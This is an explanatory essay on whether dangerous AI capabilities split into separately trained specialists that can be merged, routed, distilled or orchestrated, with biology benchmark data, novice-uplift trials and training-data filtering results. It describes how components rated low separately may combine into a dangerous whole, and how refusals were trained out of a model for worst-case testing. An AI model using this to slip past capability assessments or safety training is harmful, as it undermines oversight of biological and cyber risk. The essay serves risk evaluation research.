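# Whether dangerous AI capabilities split into separately trained specialist parts

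## What it means for a dangerous capability to split into parts

Before releasing a large AI model, developers commonly test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone do serious harm on a large scale. Most of the testing concerns biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and autonomy, which here means a system's ability to keep itself running and pursue long tasks without human direction. An assessor from the developer, a government institute or an outside auditor runs the tests and gives the model a risk rating, which applies only to that model.

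Suppose a developer has three narrower models. One knows a great deal of biology, another is good at working out why a procedure failed, and the third can plan and carry out work that takes days. Each skill or body of knowledge is a component of some larger task, and the ability to complete the whole task is a composite capability. An assessor tests the models separately and correctly gives each a low rating, since the biology model can't plan and the planner knows little biology. The developer then combines the three. Some people argue that the old ratings are informative about the combined system because the capability "decomposes", while others argue that they aren't for the same reason. The two groups are often using the word for different claims.

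### Three claims under one word

The weakest claim is that someone can list the task as steps, which is true of nearly any task a person can describe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) lists the booking of a trip to Paris as twelve capabilities, from reading the traveller's request to issuing the itinerary, with rules about which ones must be in place before another can start. Such a list doesn't measure how well any model can do any of the steps.

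A stronger claim is that testers can score each skill independently of the others. Having a list of skills does not guarantee this. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities in language models, separates what a model knows, how reliably it refuses, and how harmful its answers are. But harm can be scored only on questions the model agrees to answer, so a model that refuses almost everything leaves too few answers to score, and those few are unrepresentative. The framework avoids this problem by scoring harm on a separate set of open-ended questions. Long tasks present the same difficulty. Testers can observe a late step only in runs that completed the earlier ones, unless they build a starting point halfway through, and that starting point is probably tidier than the one the model would have reached by itself.

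The strongest claim is that a developer can train the skills apart and join them later. Good separate measurements don't guarantee that either. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Two models had each learned one task, and a third had learned both together. All three were tested on recovering a secret word that another model was hiding, which none of them had trained to do. Neither single-task model scored above 9.5%, while the jointly trained model scored 23.7%. The best of many combinations of the two single-task models scored 12.6%. Zhou and Rodolà tested only one way of joining models, so another might have done better.

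That strongest claim is unwelcome to the assessor because, if separately trained skills combine cleanly, three parts can each be correctly rated low and still make a dangerous whole. If the skills don't combine, the low ratings are closer to the truth, at least for the method of combining that failed. So an argument that a hazard "decomposes" because an expert can draw its flow chart doesn't address whether separately trained skills would combine, which is what the assessor needs to know.

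### Base models and specialists

All the models in the story above were built from a base model, a general model whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) come from training on a broad range of text and often images. Further training adjusts those weights toward one kind of work. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate worked examples, and in reinforcement learning it attempts tasks while training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The result is a specialist, a model strong in one domain or skill, which research papers usually call an "expert".

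It takes fewer resources to freeze the base model's weights and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common design, LoRA, represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train and store.

Specialists usually have some skill outside their own field. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one vision-language model and scored each in every domain. Each specialist outscored the others in its own domain. But the document-reading specialist, which had started from a version already trained on several domains, also scored 76.1 out of 100 at locating items on a computer screen. The base model scored 51.3 on that task, and the scientific-reasoning specialist scored only 15.9. Narrow training can evidently leave a neighbouring skill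 intact or severely damage it, and an assessor can't tell which has happened from the specialist's name.

### Four ways to join specialists

**Merging** works directly on the weights, by arithmetic. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the bookkeeping. Subtract the base model's weights from the specialist's, number by number, and the remainder is a task vector: a record of everything further training changed. To merge k specialists, add their task vectors back onto the base, each multiplied by a coefficient λ:

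merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × task vector₁ + λ₂ × task vector₂ + … + λₖ × task vectorₖ

With three specialists and every λ set to one third, this is just the average of the three models. In tests on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that merging two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Merging takes little or no training. Crisostomi (2026) notes in *Model Merging* that people do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, so people other than the original developer can combine published specialists. Merging also adds almost nothing to the training compute that some rules use to classify models.

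The formula needs a shared base both for the subtraction and to keep the specialists' units in matching positions. The units within a layer of a network can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a simple network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two networks trained from separate random starts settle into different arrangements. The unit in position 412 of one does a different job from the unit in position 412 of the other, and averaging their weights produces a unit that does neither. Specialists trained from one base inherit its arrangement, so their positions still match.

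They also tend to stay near the base and so near each other. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on how much averaging two models can raise the loss (the training measure of error). The averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most (C/8) × d², where d is the distance between the two models' weights and C measures how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance therefore reduces this maximum increase to a quarter.

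Specialists that share a common base can still drift apart with enough further training. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared ways of recombining six specialists after heavy further training. Three merging methods preserved between 24% and 42% of the specialists' average gain over their common starting model. Merging worked better for Chang and colleagues, whose equal-weight merge of their five specialists closed about 74% of the gap between the base and the best specialist in each domain.

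**Routing** keeps each specialist's changes separate inside one network and chooses how to mix them for each input, so each λ in the formula becomes a function of the input instead of a fixed number. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compared the options using ten adapters on a small language model and 256 test tasks. Routing had the lowest error of any method that wasn't given the task's identity. Merging did worse than even the crude method of running all ten adapters and averaging their predictions. A router that gives one specialist nearly all the weight is close to selecting a single model, which suits a question within one domain, but it is less clear how such a router handles a question that spans two.

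**Multi-teacher distillation** trains a new model, the student, to imitate several specialists. In the version now common, the student writes its own answer to a prompt. At each position in that answer, the specialist for the prompt's domain then gives its own probabilities for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities p toward the specialist's q by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible tokens, which is zero when p and q are identical. Several leading developers now build their general models this way. The 2026 *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, which describes a coding model, gives as a reason the "see-saw effect" of merging, in which improving one domain often degraded another.

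The full distillation recipe of Liang and colleagues preserved 97% of the specialists' gain, while merging preserved at most 42%. But they scored each of the six capabilities separately, four of them on undisclosed internal tests, and the student learned from only one domain's specialist on each training prompt. A student can therefore match every specialist in its own domain without anyone having checked whether it can use two of their skills in one piece of work.

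**Orchestration** runs specialist models side by side, with a program or another model dividing the work among them. The models don't need a shared base or even a shared architecture, and they lose no ability because their weights don't change. Spera formalizes the assessor's problem for these systems. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden goal requires both, so the pair can reach the goal though neither agent can alone. Checking agents one by one therefore can't rule out the combination. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Spera also found such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public tool-use benchmarks. Those runs involved ordinary tasks, and a provisional patent covers the paper's method, so the figure is at best a hint about hazardous tasks.

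### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the ratings and the combination can be. Take a task with three components, all of them necessary. Each specialist handles its own component correctly 90% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Working alone, any one of them completes the task with probability

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

Letting all three specialists try separately and keeping any success brings that only to about 2.7%. Now combine them without loss, so that the result has 0.9 on every component:

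0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 72.9%.

That is 81 times the rate of a lone specialist. If a poor merge reduces the combination's chance of success on each component to 0.6, it still succeeds 21.6% of the time, which is 24 times the lone specialist's rate. The chance on each component would have to fall to about 0.21 before the combination did no better than a lone specialist.

The recovery rates from Liang and colleagues give a feel for the range. Say the base model also starts at 0.1 on each component, so that each specialist has gained 0.8. A merge that preserves 42% of the gain then holds about 0.44 on each component and completes the task 8% of the time. Distillation that preserves 97% holds about 0.88 and completes it 67% of the time. (This is only an illustration: their rates are averages over six everyday capabilities, none of them hazardous.)

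The gap between a lone specialist and the lossless combination depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. The specialists that Chang and colleagues trained mostly scored above 50 out of 100 outside their own domains. With 0.5 in place of 0.1, a lone specialist succeeds 22.5% of the time and the combination only about three times as often, and an assessor would already have seen signs of danger when testing the specialists separately. Adding components widens the gap. With five components instead of three, and 0.1 restored, the lone specialist succeeds 0.009% of the time and the combination 59%.

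Multiplying the success rates assumes that success on one component is independent of success on the others. This matters less for the lossless combination, whose success rate must lie between 70% and 90% whatever the pattern of failures. It matters more for the poor combination, whose three components each succeed 60% of the time. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from zero, if at least one component fails on every attempt, to 60%, if all three always fail together.

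The example also leaves out the substitutes that are often available for a missing component. If the user is an expert who supplies one of the missing skills at 0.9, the lone specialist rises from 0.9% to 8.1%. Repeated attempts can also substitute for skill when failures are easy to notice and set the user back little. A step that works one time in ten works at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. When such substitutes are available, the example's ratings for the specialists are too low.

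### Integration as a component of its own

The multiplication also assumes that a system with all three skills will use them together. But someone or something has to recognise which skill the moment calls for, carry the result of one step into the next in a usable form, and notice when an earlier step has quietly gone wrong. A person can know the chemistry and the equipment and still be hopeless at running a laboratory. If this work of integration has its own chance of failing, it belongs in the product as a further factor:

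success = integration × component₁ × component₂ × component₃

| | Integration 1.0 | Integration 0.5 | Integration 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist alone (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Poor combination (0.6 on each) | 21.6% | 10.8% | 2.2% |
| Lossless combination (0.9 on each) | 72.9% | 36.5% | 7.3% |

If integration has a 0.1 probability of success, even a lossless combination succeeds only 7.3% of the time, less often than a poor combination does when integration is certain to succeed. The combination remains 81 times as likely to succeed as the lone specialist as long as both are equally good at integration, and there is no strong reason to think they are.

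A lot depends on where integration comes from. If the base model already has it, every specialist inherits some and the factor is close to 1. A specialist may also learn it in training, as when a developer trains a model for long-horizon planning, and that specialist then supplies both a component and the integration. Or integration may develop only when one model practises the skills together. The resulting ability is superadditive, meaning that it is strong in a jointly trained model and weak in every model trained on one part. The secret-word test of Zhou and Rodolà fits this pattern. With orchestration, a programmer can also write the integration by hand, deciding in advance which model does what and checking the results between steps.

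Testing the components one at a time doesn't measure integration, because a test of a single skill doesn't require any. To measure it, the assessor has to give the combined system a composed task, one that needs two or more of the separately trained skills at once.

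## Biology: knowledge, troubleshooting and laboratory work

Someone who wanted to misuse biology would need facts, a workable plan, materials, laboratory skill, and the ability to figure out why an experiment had failed. Evaluators test several of these separately, and AI developers use some of the tests to rate models before release. Researchers have now run the tests on enough of the same models, and on enough people working with those models, to partly answer whether the capability divides along those lines, although nobody designed the tests for that purpose.

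### The components and their tests

Factual knowledge is the easiest component to test. The biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, from which its makers removed the most sensitive material. The human baseline of 60.5% comes from only two experts, who worked without reference material. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for 18 models, all above that baseline. Even a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 71.6%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 87.7%. Because every model passes, an assessor can't use the baseline to decide which models to worry about.

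Two other tests measure whether a model can find what is wrong with a protocol, the written step-by-step procedure for an experiment. Each of BioLP-Bench's 800 cases contains a deliberate mistake that would make the experiment fail, and the model has to find it while ignoring harmless changes. Experts succeed 38.4% of the time. ProtocolQA describes a procedure and a disappointing result, then offers a choice of remedies. Experts score 79.0% on it. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which ended in July 2025, the best scores were 45.1% on BioLP-Bench (o4-mini again) and 76.9% on ProtocolQA (DeepSeek-R1). Those figures are old for this field, and *LABBench2* (2026) has since updated the suite that includes ProtocolQA.

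Troubleshooting at the bench also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test to capture some of it, with 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Test-takers must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten, so a blind guess succeeds at best one time in sixteen. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the latest models at 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists. Future scores may not be comparable, because some developers now use a second version with 107 text-only questions. Reflection AI's *Beam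 Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that anyone can download, uses that version.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests design work done with software. Models were given programming tools and three tasks: designing pieces of DNA to a specification, programming a laboratory robot, and solving a dual-use design problem with no published solution. Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, who could also program, averaged 0.33, 0.20 and 0.22 out of 1 on the three tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, 1.00 and 0.78. The human scores are probably too low, because a biologist would normally use a purpose-built design tool for the DNA task instead of writing a program, and some of the experts lost marks to coding errors.

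A chatbot can't do hands-on laboratory work by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* comes fairly close to testing this work with BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks published in November 2026 that involve interpreting raw results from routine experiments. For the physical work, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model's help than without it.

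### Are models strong on one component and weak on another?

If knowledge and troubleshooting divided cleanly, some models would have plenty of one and little of the other, and the imbalance would run in both directions. Shanghai AI Lab's results are good for checking this because the same models took all the tests. Here are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | Knowledge (WMDP) | Finding the mistake (BioLP-Bench) | Choosing the remedy (ProtocolQA) |
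|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | 38.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1 | 12.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.7 | 8.0 | 36.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 82.2 | 21.6 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3 | 20.9 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 44.6 | 63.9 |
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 45.1 | 64.8 |

Some models have strong textbook knowledge but troubleshoot poorly, and none of the listed models show the reverse. Llama 3.1 405B has more textbook knowledge than Claude Sonnet 4 but finds barely a quarter as many mistakes on BioLP-Bench. Every model that scored above 25% on BioLP-Bench also scored at least 83% on the knowledge test. Knowledge is therefore not enough for troubleshooting, though troubleshooting may well depend on it. These scores can't settle whether it does, because every model listed has extensive biological knowledge. Settling this would require a capable model trained without that knowledge.

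Only one pair of models in the table clearly swaps order between tests. DeepSeek-R1 is well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at choosing a remedy (ProtocolQA) and far behind at finding a mistake (BioLP-Bench), yet Shanghai AI Lab treats both tests as measures of protocol troubleshooting, supposedly a single component. The format may explain some of the difference, since recognising the right answer in a list is easier than finding an error unprompted. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.3% on ProtocolQA and 2.3% on BioLP-Bench. Three of the 18 models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 21 sets of scores. Across those, the correlation between the two troubleshooting tests is about 0.7, about the same as the correlation between ProtocolQA and the knowledge test. If the names of the tests marked real boundaries, the two troubleshooting tests should be more closely correlated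 with each other than ProtocolQA is with the knowledge test.

The Qwen and QwQ rows are the most useful for judging specialists. Alibaba built QwQ 32B from its Qwen2.5 line with a focus on reasoning. Compared with the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, QwQ scores 1.5 points higher on knowledge, 13.6 higher on finding mistakes and 21.3 higher on choosing remedies. The older model seems to have had much of the biology it needed but couldn't use it. With reasoning training added, the model finds nearly three times as many mistakes, though still far fewer than an expert does. An assessor looking at the two parts separately could reasonably have rated the older model low because it was very poor at troubleshooting, and rated general reasoning training as harmless because it isn't about biology.

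ABC-Bench also has an apparent crossover. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 at designing DNA and 0.51 at programming the robot, while Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released alongside it, scored 0.71 and 0.93. However, Opus 4 refused at least half of the DNA problems, and Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the average, so its 0.71 may be unrepresentative. Each task is also a small composed task that requires both biology and programming, so a low score doesn't show which skill was lacking.

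All of this evidence comes from general models. *Reasoning4Sciences* notes that researchers in this area mostly test general-purpose reasoning models. As far as the published tests show, nobody has combined a model that knows biology but can't troubleshoot with one that can troubleshoot but knows no biology, and run the same tests on the result.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Test scores are only worth collecting if they help predict performance on whole tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with such tasks in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with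 ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. For each task they got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, which also held supplies they didn't need, but no instructions or teacher. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

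Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance could produce.

The models did seem to help with some parts. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group's successes came about six days sooner. The difference in success rates falls just short of conventional statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly every session it widened to 79.7% against 62.5%, which is significant. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical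 model they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

The trial found no sign that an uplift of 1.4 on each task compounds, although only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If the three core tasks were independent, making success on each 1.4 times as likely would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. There is also good reason to doubt that the gains multiply this way, because the clearest help came in the task that most people could already do, and making an easy step easier does little for someone who will get stuck at a hard one.

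Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial is a fair check on what such scores predict. The scores suggested a larger benefit than the trial found. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 40.4% of the model group and 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. A separate panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% and 12%. Both forecasts were much too high for the model group and also too high for the internet group. The low completion rates left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is much stronger evidence against the very large effect people had expected than against a moderate one.

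### Why good scores didn't turn into finished work

One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work properly. They were also novices who had to think up their own questions, whereas experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language and picked out the relevant details. A novice doesn't know which details matter and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

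But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method. The trial's own data fit this finding. In the DNA task, the model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, and was right about as often. The paper also reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If wrong advice was a main cause of failure in 2025, the same trial might come out differently today, and the 5.2% figure shouldn't reassure anyone about current systems.

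Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models available in the trial, scored 0.96 at designing DNA on ABC-Bench. The two tasks aren't identical, and on the benchmark the model had a precise specification and could run code, while the trial's participants typed questions into a chat window. Still, the score suggests that some of what the novices lacked in the laboratory was already in the models, but they didn't know how to get it out.

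Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse, because the simplest route needs only foundational laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports them: more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a standard example of a skill that students learn from a mentor. But very few people completed all three core tasks, so foundational skills may take a novice only part of the way.

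The trial's main outcome was whether the same person succeeded at three separate tasks, so it doesn't measure integration. The researchers supplied key materials for the later tasks, and nobody had to make a virus from DNA they had prepared themselves. Participants also didn't have to buy supplies or set up a laboratory. A complete project would have been harder for both groups.

### The same kind of novice at a computer

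A second study from 2026 seems to contradict the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used several leading models and others used only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate.

That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the contrast with the laboratory trial. Accuracy rose from roughly 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4, which is the fairer comparison with the trial's 1.4. Converted the same way, the study's 95% interval is about 2.4 to 5.3, while the trial's is 0.74 to 2.62. The intervals overlap slightly, so the results differ considerably but do not directly contradict each other.

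On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts outscored novices even when the novices had models. Ten people did nearly all of this part of the study, alternating between working with and without models, so the individual scores are less reliable than they look.

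The most likely reason for the gap between the studies is how much of the work the person had to do. At a computer, the model can produce the whole answer and the person only has to pass it on. The person often made the result worse. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, the novice has to do all the physical work and can fail even with a perfect answer from the model. The scoring also matters, because a benchmark question is a single short problem, while the trial's main outcome required success at three long ones.

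One of the eight task sets was a long, expert-level design problem in virology, and there the uplift disappeared. The group with models scored 0.534 and the group without scored 0.582. This is at most suggestive evidence that help with short questions doesn't add up to help with a long task, because the study had two problems on this task set. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, which took away much of what a model could have contributed. They had also accidentally left out a required section of the instructions.

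Neither study covers people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial found no effect of prior experience, but it was very unlikely to detect one because it had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant skills.

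### OpenAI's biology and cyber variants

OpenAI has deliberately trained hazardous specialist models. In 2025 it was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss, a general model, and wanted to estimate how dangerous an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. They then trained one variant to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, with a terminal and 264 practice challenges. Both variants started from nearly finished versions of the same model.

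The biology variant improved a lot, mostly because of the removal of refusals and the browser. The new biology training seems to have mattered less. The variant did well on written questions, including some about tacit knowledge, and on average it matched o3 across four of SecureBio's tests. On OpenAI's own tests, it was one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge and behind on the rest. It remained below expert level at debugging protocols, even though the team had noticed this weakness early and built extra training material for it. The targeted training didn't close the gap between knowledge and troubleshooting, which also appears in Shanghai AI Lab's scores.

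The cyber variant hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and without hints neither it nor any other model in the comparison completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. Those are largely failures of integration, and more training in one specialty did little to fix them.

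OpenAI rated each variant separately, and Wallace and colleagues report no test of the two combined. The variants could have been merged because they shared a base model. Merging them would probably have added little, since neither variant's training targeted the cyber variant's main weakness. Adding a third variant, trained for long-horizon work, would have been more worrying. The team left that domain out because it judged the model to be far from dangerous in it and didn't expect a little extra training to change that.

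OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what other open models already offered, and it published the weights. But the paper warns that a series of such releases could raise open models to a dangerous level without any single one standing out. It also says that if progress continues at the same pace, even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also tightened their precautions in 2025.

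Open models have since improved. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, scored 0.75, 0.73 and 0.44 on the three ABC-Bench tasks, about two to four times the experts' averages, and rarely refused. Reflection AI trained its open model, Beam, partly as separate specialists, which it then merged by distillation. Beam's technical report includes evaluations for biological weapons and cyber offence.

### Programmes that had the specialists

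People were assembling specialists to build biological weapons long before language models existed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and on the records of smaller programmes. She finds that the work was slow and expensive and rarely produced what its sponsors wanted, even when well funded. In her account, the main obstacle was specialised knowledge, much of it tacit, and a programme's success depended on how well its people could create that knowledge and pass it on. Secrecy made this harder because covert programmes have to limit who talks to whom, which separates people who need to solve problems together.

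Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, ran the best-known chemical and biological weapons programmes outside government. The cult had money, time and scientifically trained members. Its chemical programme killed people, but its biological programme failed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, describe a hierarchy that was good at starting and funding projects but bad at judging their progress.

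These histories suggest that staff qualifications are a poor guide to what an organisation can do, much as test scores are a poor guide to what a novice with a chatbot can do. But they don't isolate integration as the cause, because Aum's scientists also lacked particular skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a simpler explanation for the rarity of successful attacks, which is that most people don't want to carry one out and those who do seldom have the expertise.

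### Could a model do the integrating?

The obvious reply to the historical argument is that these problems don't apply to a model. One system can hold the knowledge that a programme once had to spread over several departments, so secrecy between colleagues can't keep that knowledge apart. Zhang and colleagues make a version of this argument, citing Ouagrham-Gormley on expertise as a barrier and saying that models may be lowering it. Their results support this for work at a computer, where the model often did better alone than with a novice using it.

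Liu and colleagues had o4-mini write the program for a real laboratory robot. A person told the model what was on the robot's deck and passed back any error messages, but did not correct the code. All three attempts produced the right DNA. The model had done worse in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its own work there, whereas in the laboratory the person kept returning the errors until the program ran. The person therefore did part of the integration, but that part needed no knowledge of biology, and a short script could probably have done it.

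*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a plan and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. The person making the request needs much less practical skill than before. However, Turner notes that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, fixed some of the breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells, and didn't test whether a novice could do anything dangerous.

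In a laboratory like this, much of the tacit knowledge has moved from the user to the people who built it, which changes what an assessor should test. The trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models did not help untrained people very much at an ordinary bench. A specialist biology model that earned a low rating in such a trial could be far more capable when connected to a planning model and instruments that already work.

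## Biological knowledge left out of training: can one component be removed alone?

Every model in Shanghai AI Lab's tests had plenty of biological knowledge, so the scores couldn't show whether troubleshooting depends on it. A more direct test is to train a model on text with the relevant biology removed and see what it can still do. If knowledge is a separate component, the model should know little about hazardous biology but do everything else about as well as a model trained on the full text.

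### Hazardous knowledge rises with general ability

Scores from ordinary models give some reason to doubt that knowledge will come away so cleanly. For Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, the question was whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that varies most between models. That one mix accounted for 71% of the variation, so a model's value on it serves as a rough measure of general ability. Its rank correlation with scores on the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, was 0.875. The correlation between WMDP biology scores and training compute was even higher, at 0.911. (The paper prints both figures with a minus sign because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety.)

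Some of that agreement arises because the general tests include a medical exam and a broad exam with questions on biology and virology. But the cybersecurity part of WMDP overlaps much less with the general tests, and its correlation with general ability was still 0.86.

Later analyses also find that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in benchmark scores and a second of borderline significance, while the rest looked like noise. The second component seemed to combine strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and maths. Epoch AI cautions that some of the correlations are inflated because models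 released years apart differ on almost any task.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same technique to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. These correlations also depend on how developers build the models. Developers mostly train on similar web text, so a bigger model trained on more text learns more virology along with more of everything else. The scores would then rise together even if the virology knowledge were stored in separate weights and no other ability relied on it.

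### Filtering out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering biological knowledge out of the training data. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They started with 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous topics, collected by WMDP's makers. They used a language model to extract technical terms from most of these papers, choosing terms that seldom appear in general text, and compiled a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any training document containing at least two of them.

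The blocklist was deliberately crude. On a mixed test sample, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. An optional second stage used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents and return some of them to the training data. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and worked instructions. The "strong" filter discarded every flagged document, 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it discarded only 5.0%. The filtered models repeated a small amount of their remaining text so that every model trained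 on the same number of tokens.

Measuring the effect took some care, because WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when blind guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped nearly a third of the questions, which three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. Instead, the testers calculate how likely the model finds each answer separately and count the likeliest as its choice. The results, in per cent, were:

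| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choices shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Broad academic exam (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the answers were rated separately, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. With the choices shown, both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Test-taking tricks and ordinary biology that the filter left in may each explain some of that remaining margin. An assessor who used only one format could conclude that the knowledge was gone or that much of it remained, depending on the format.

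General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a seven-point gain on one reading test, which is more likely an accident of the training mix than a benefit of filtering out biology.

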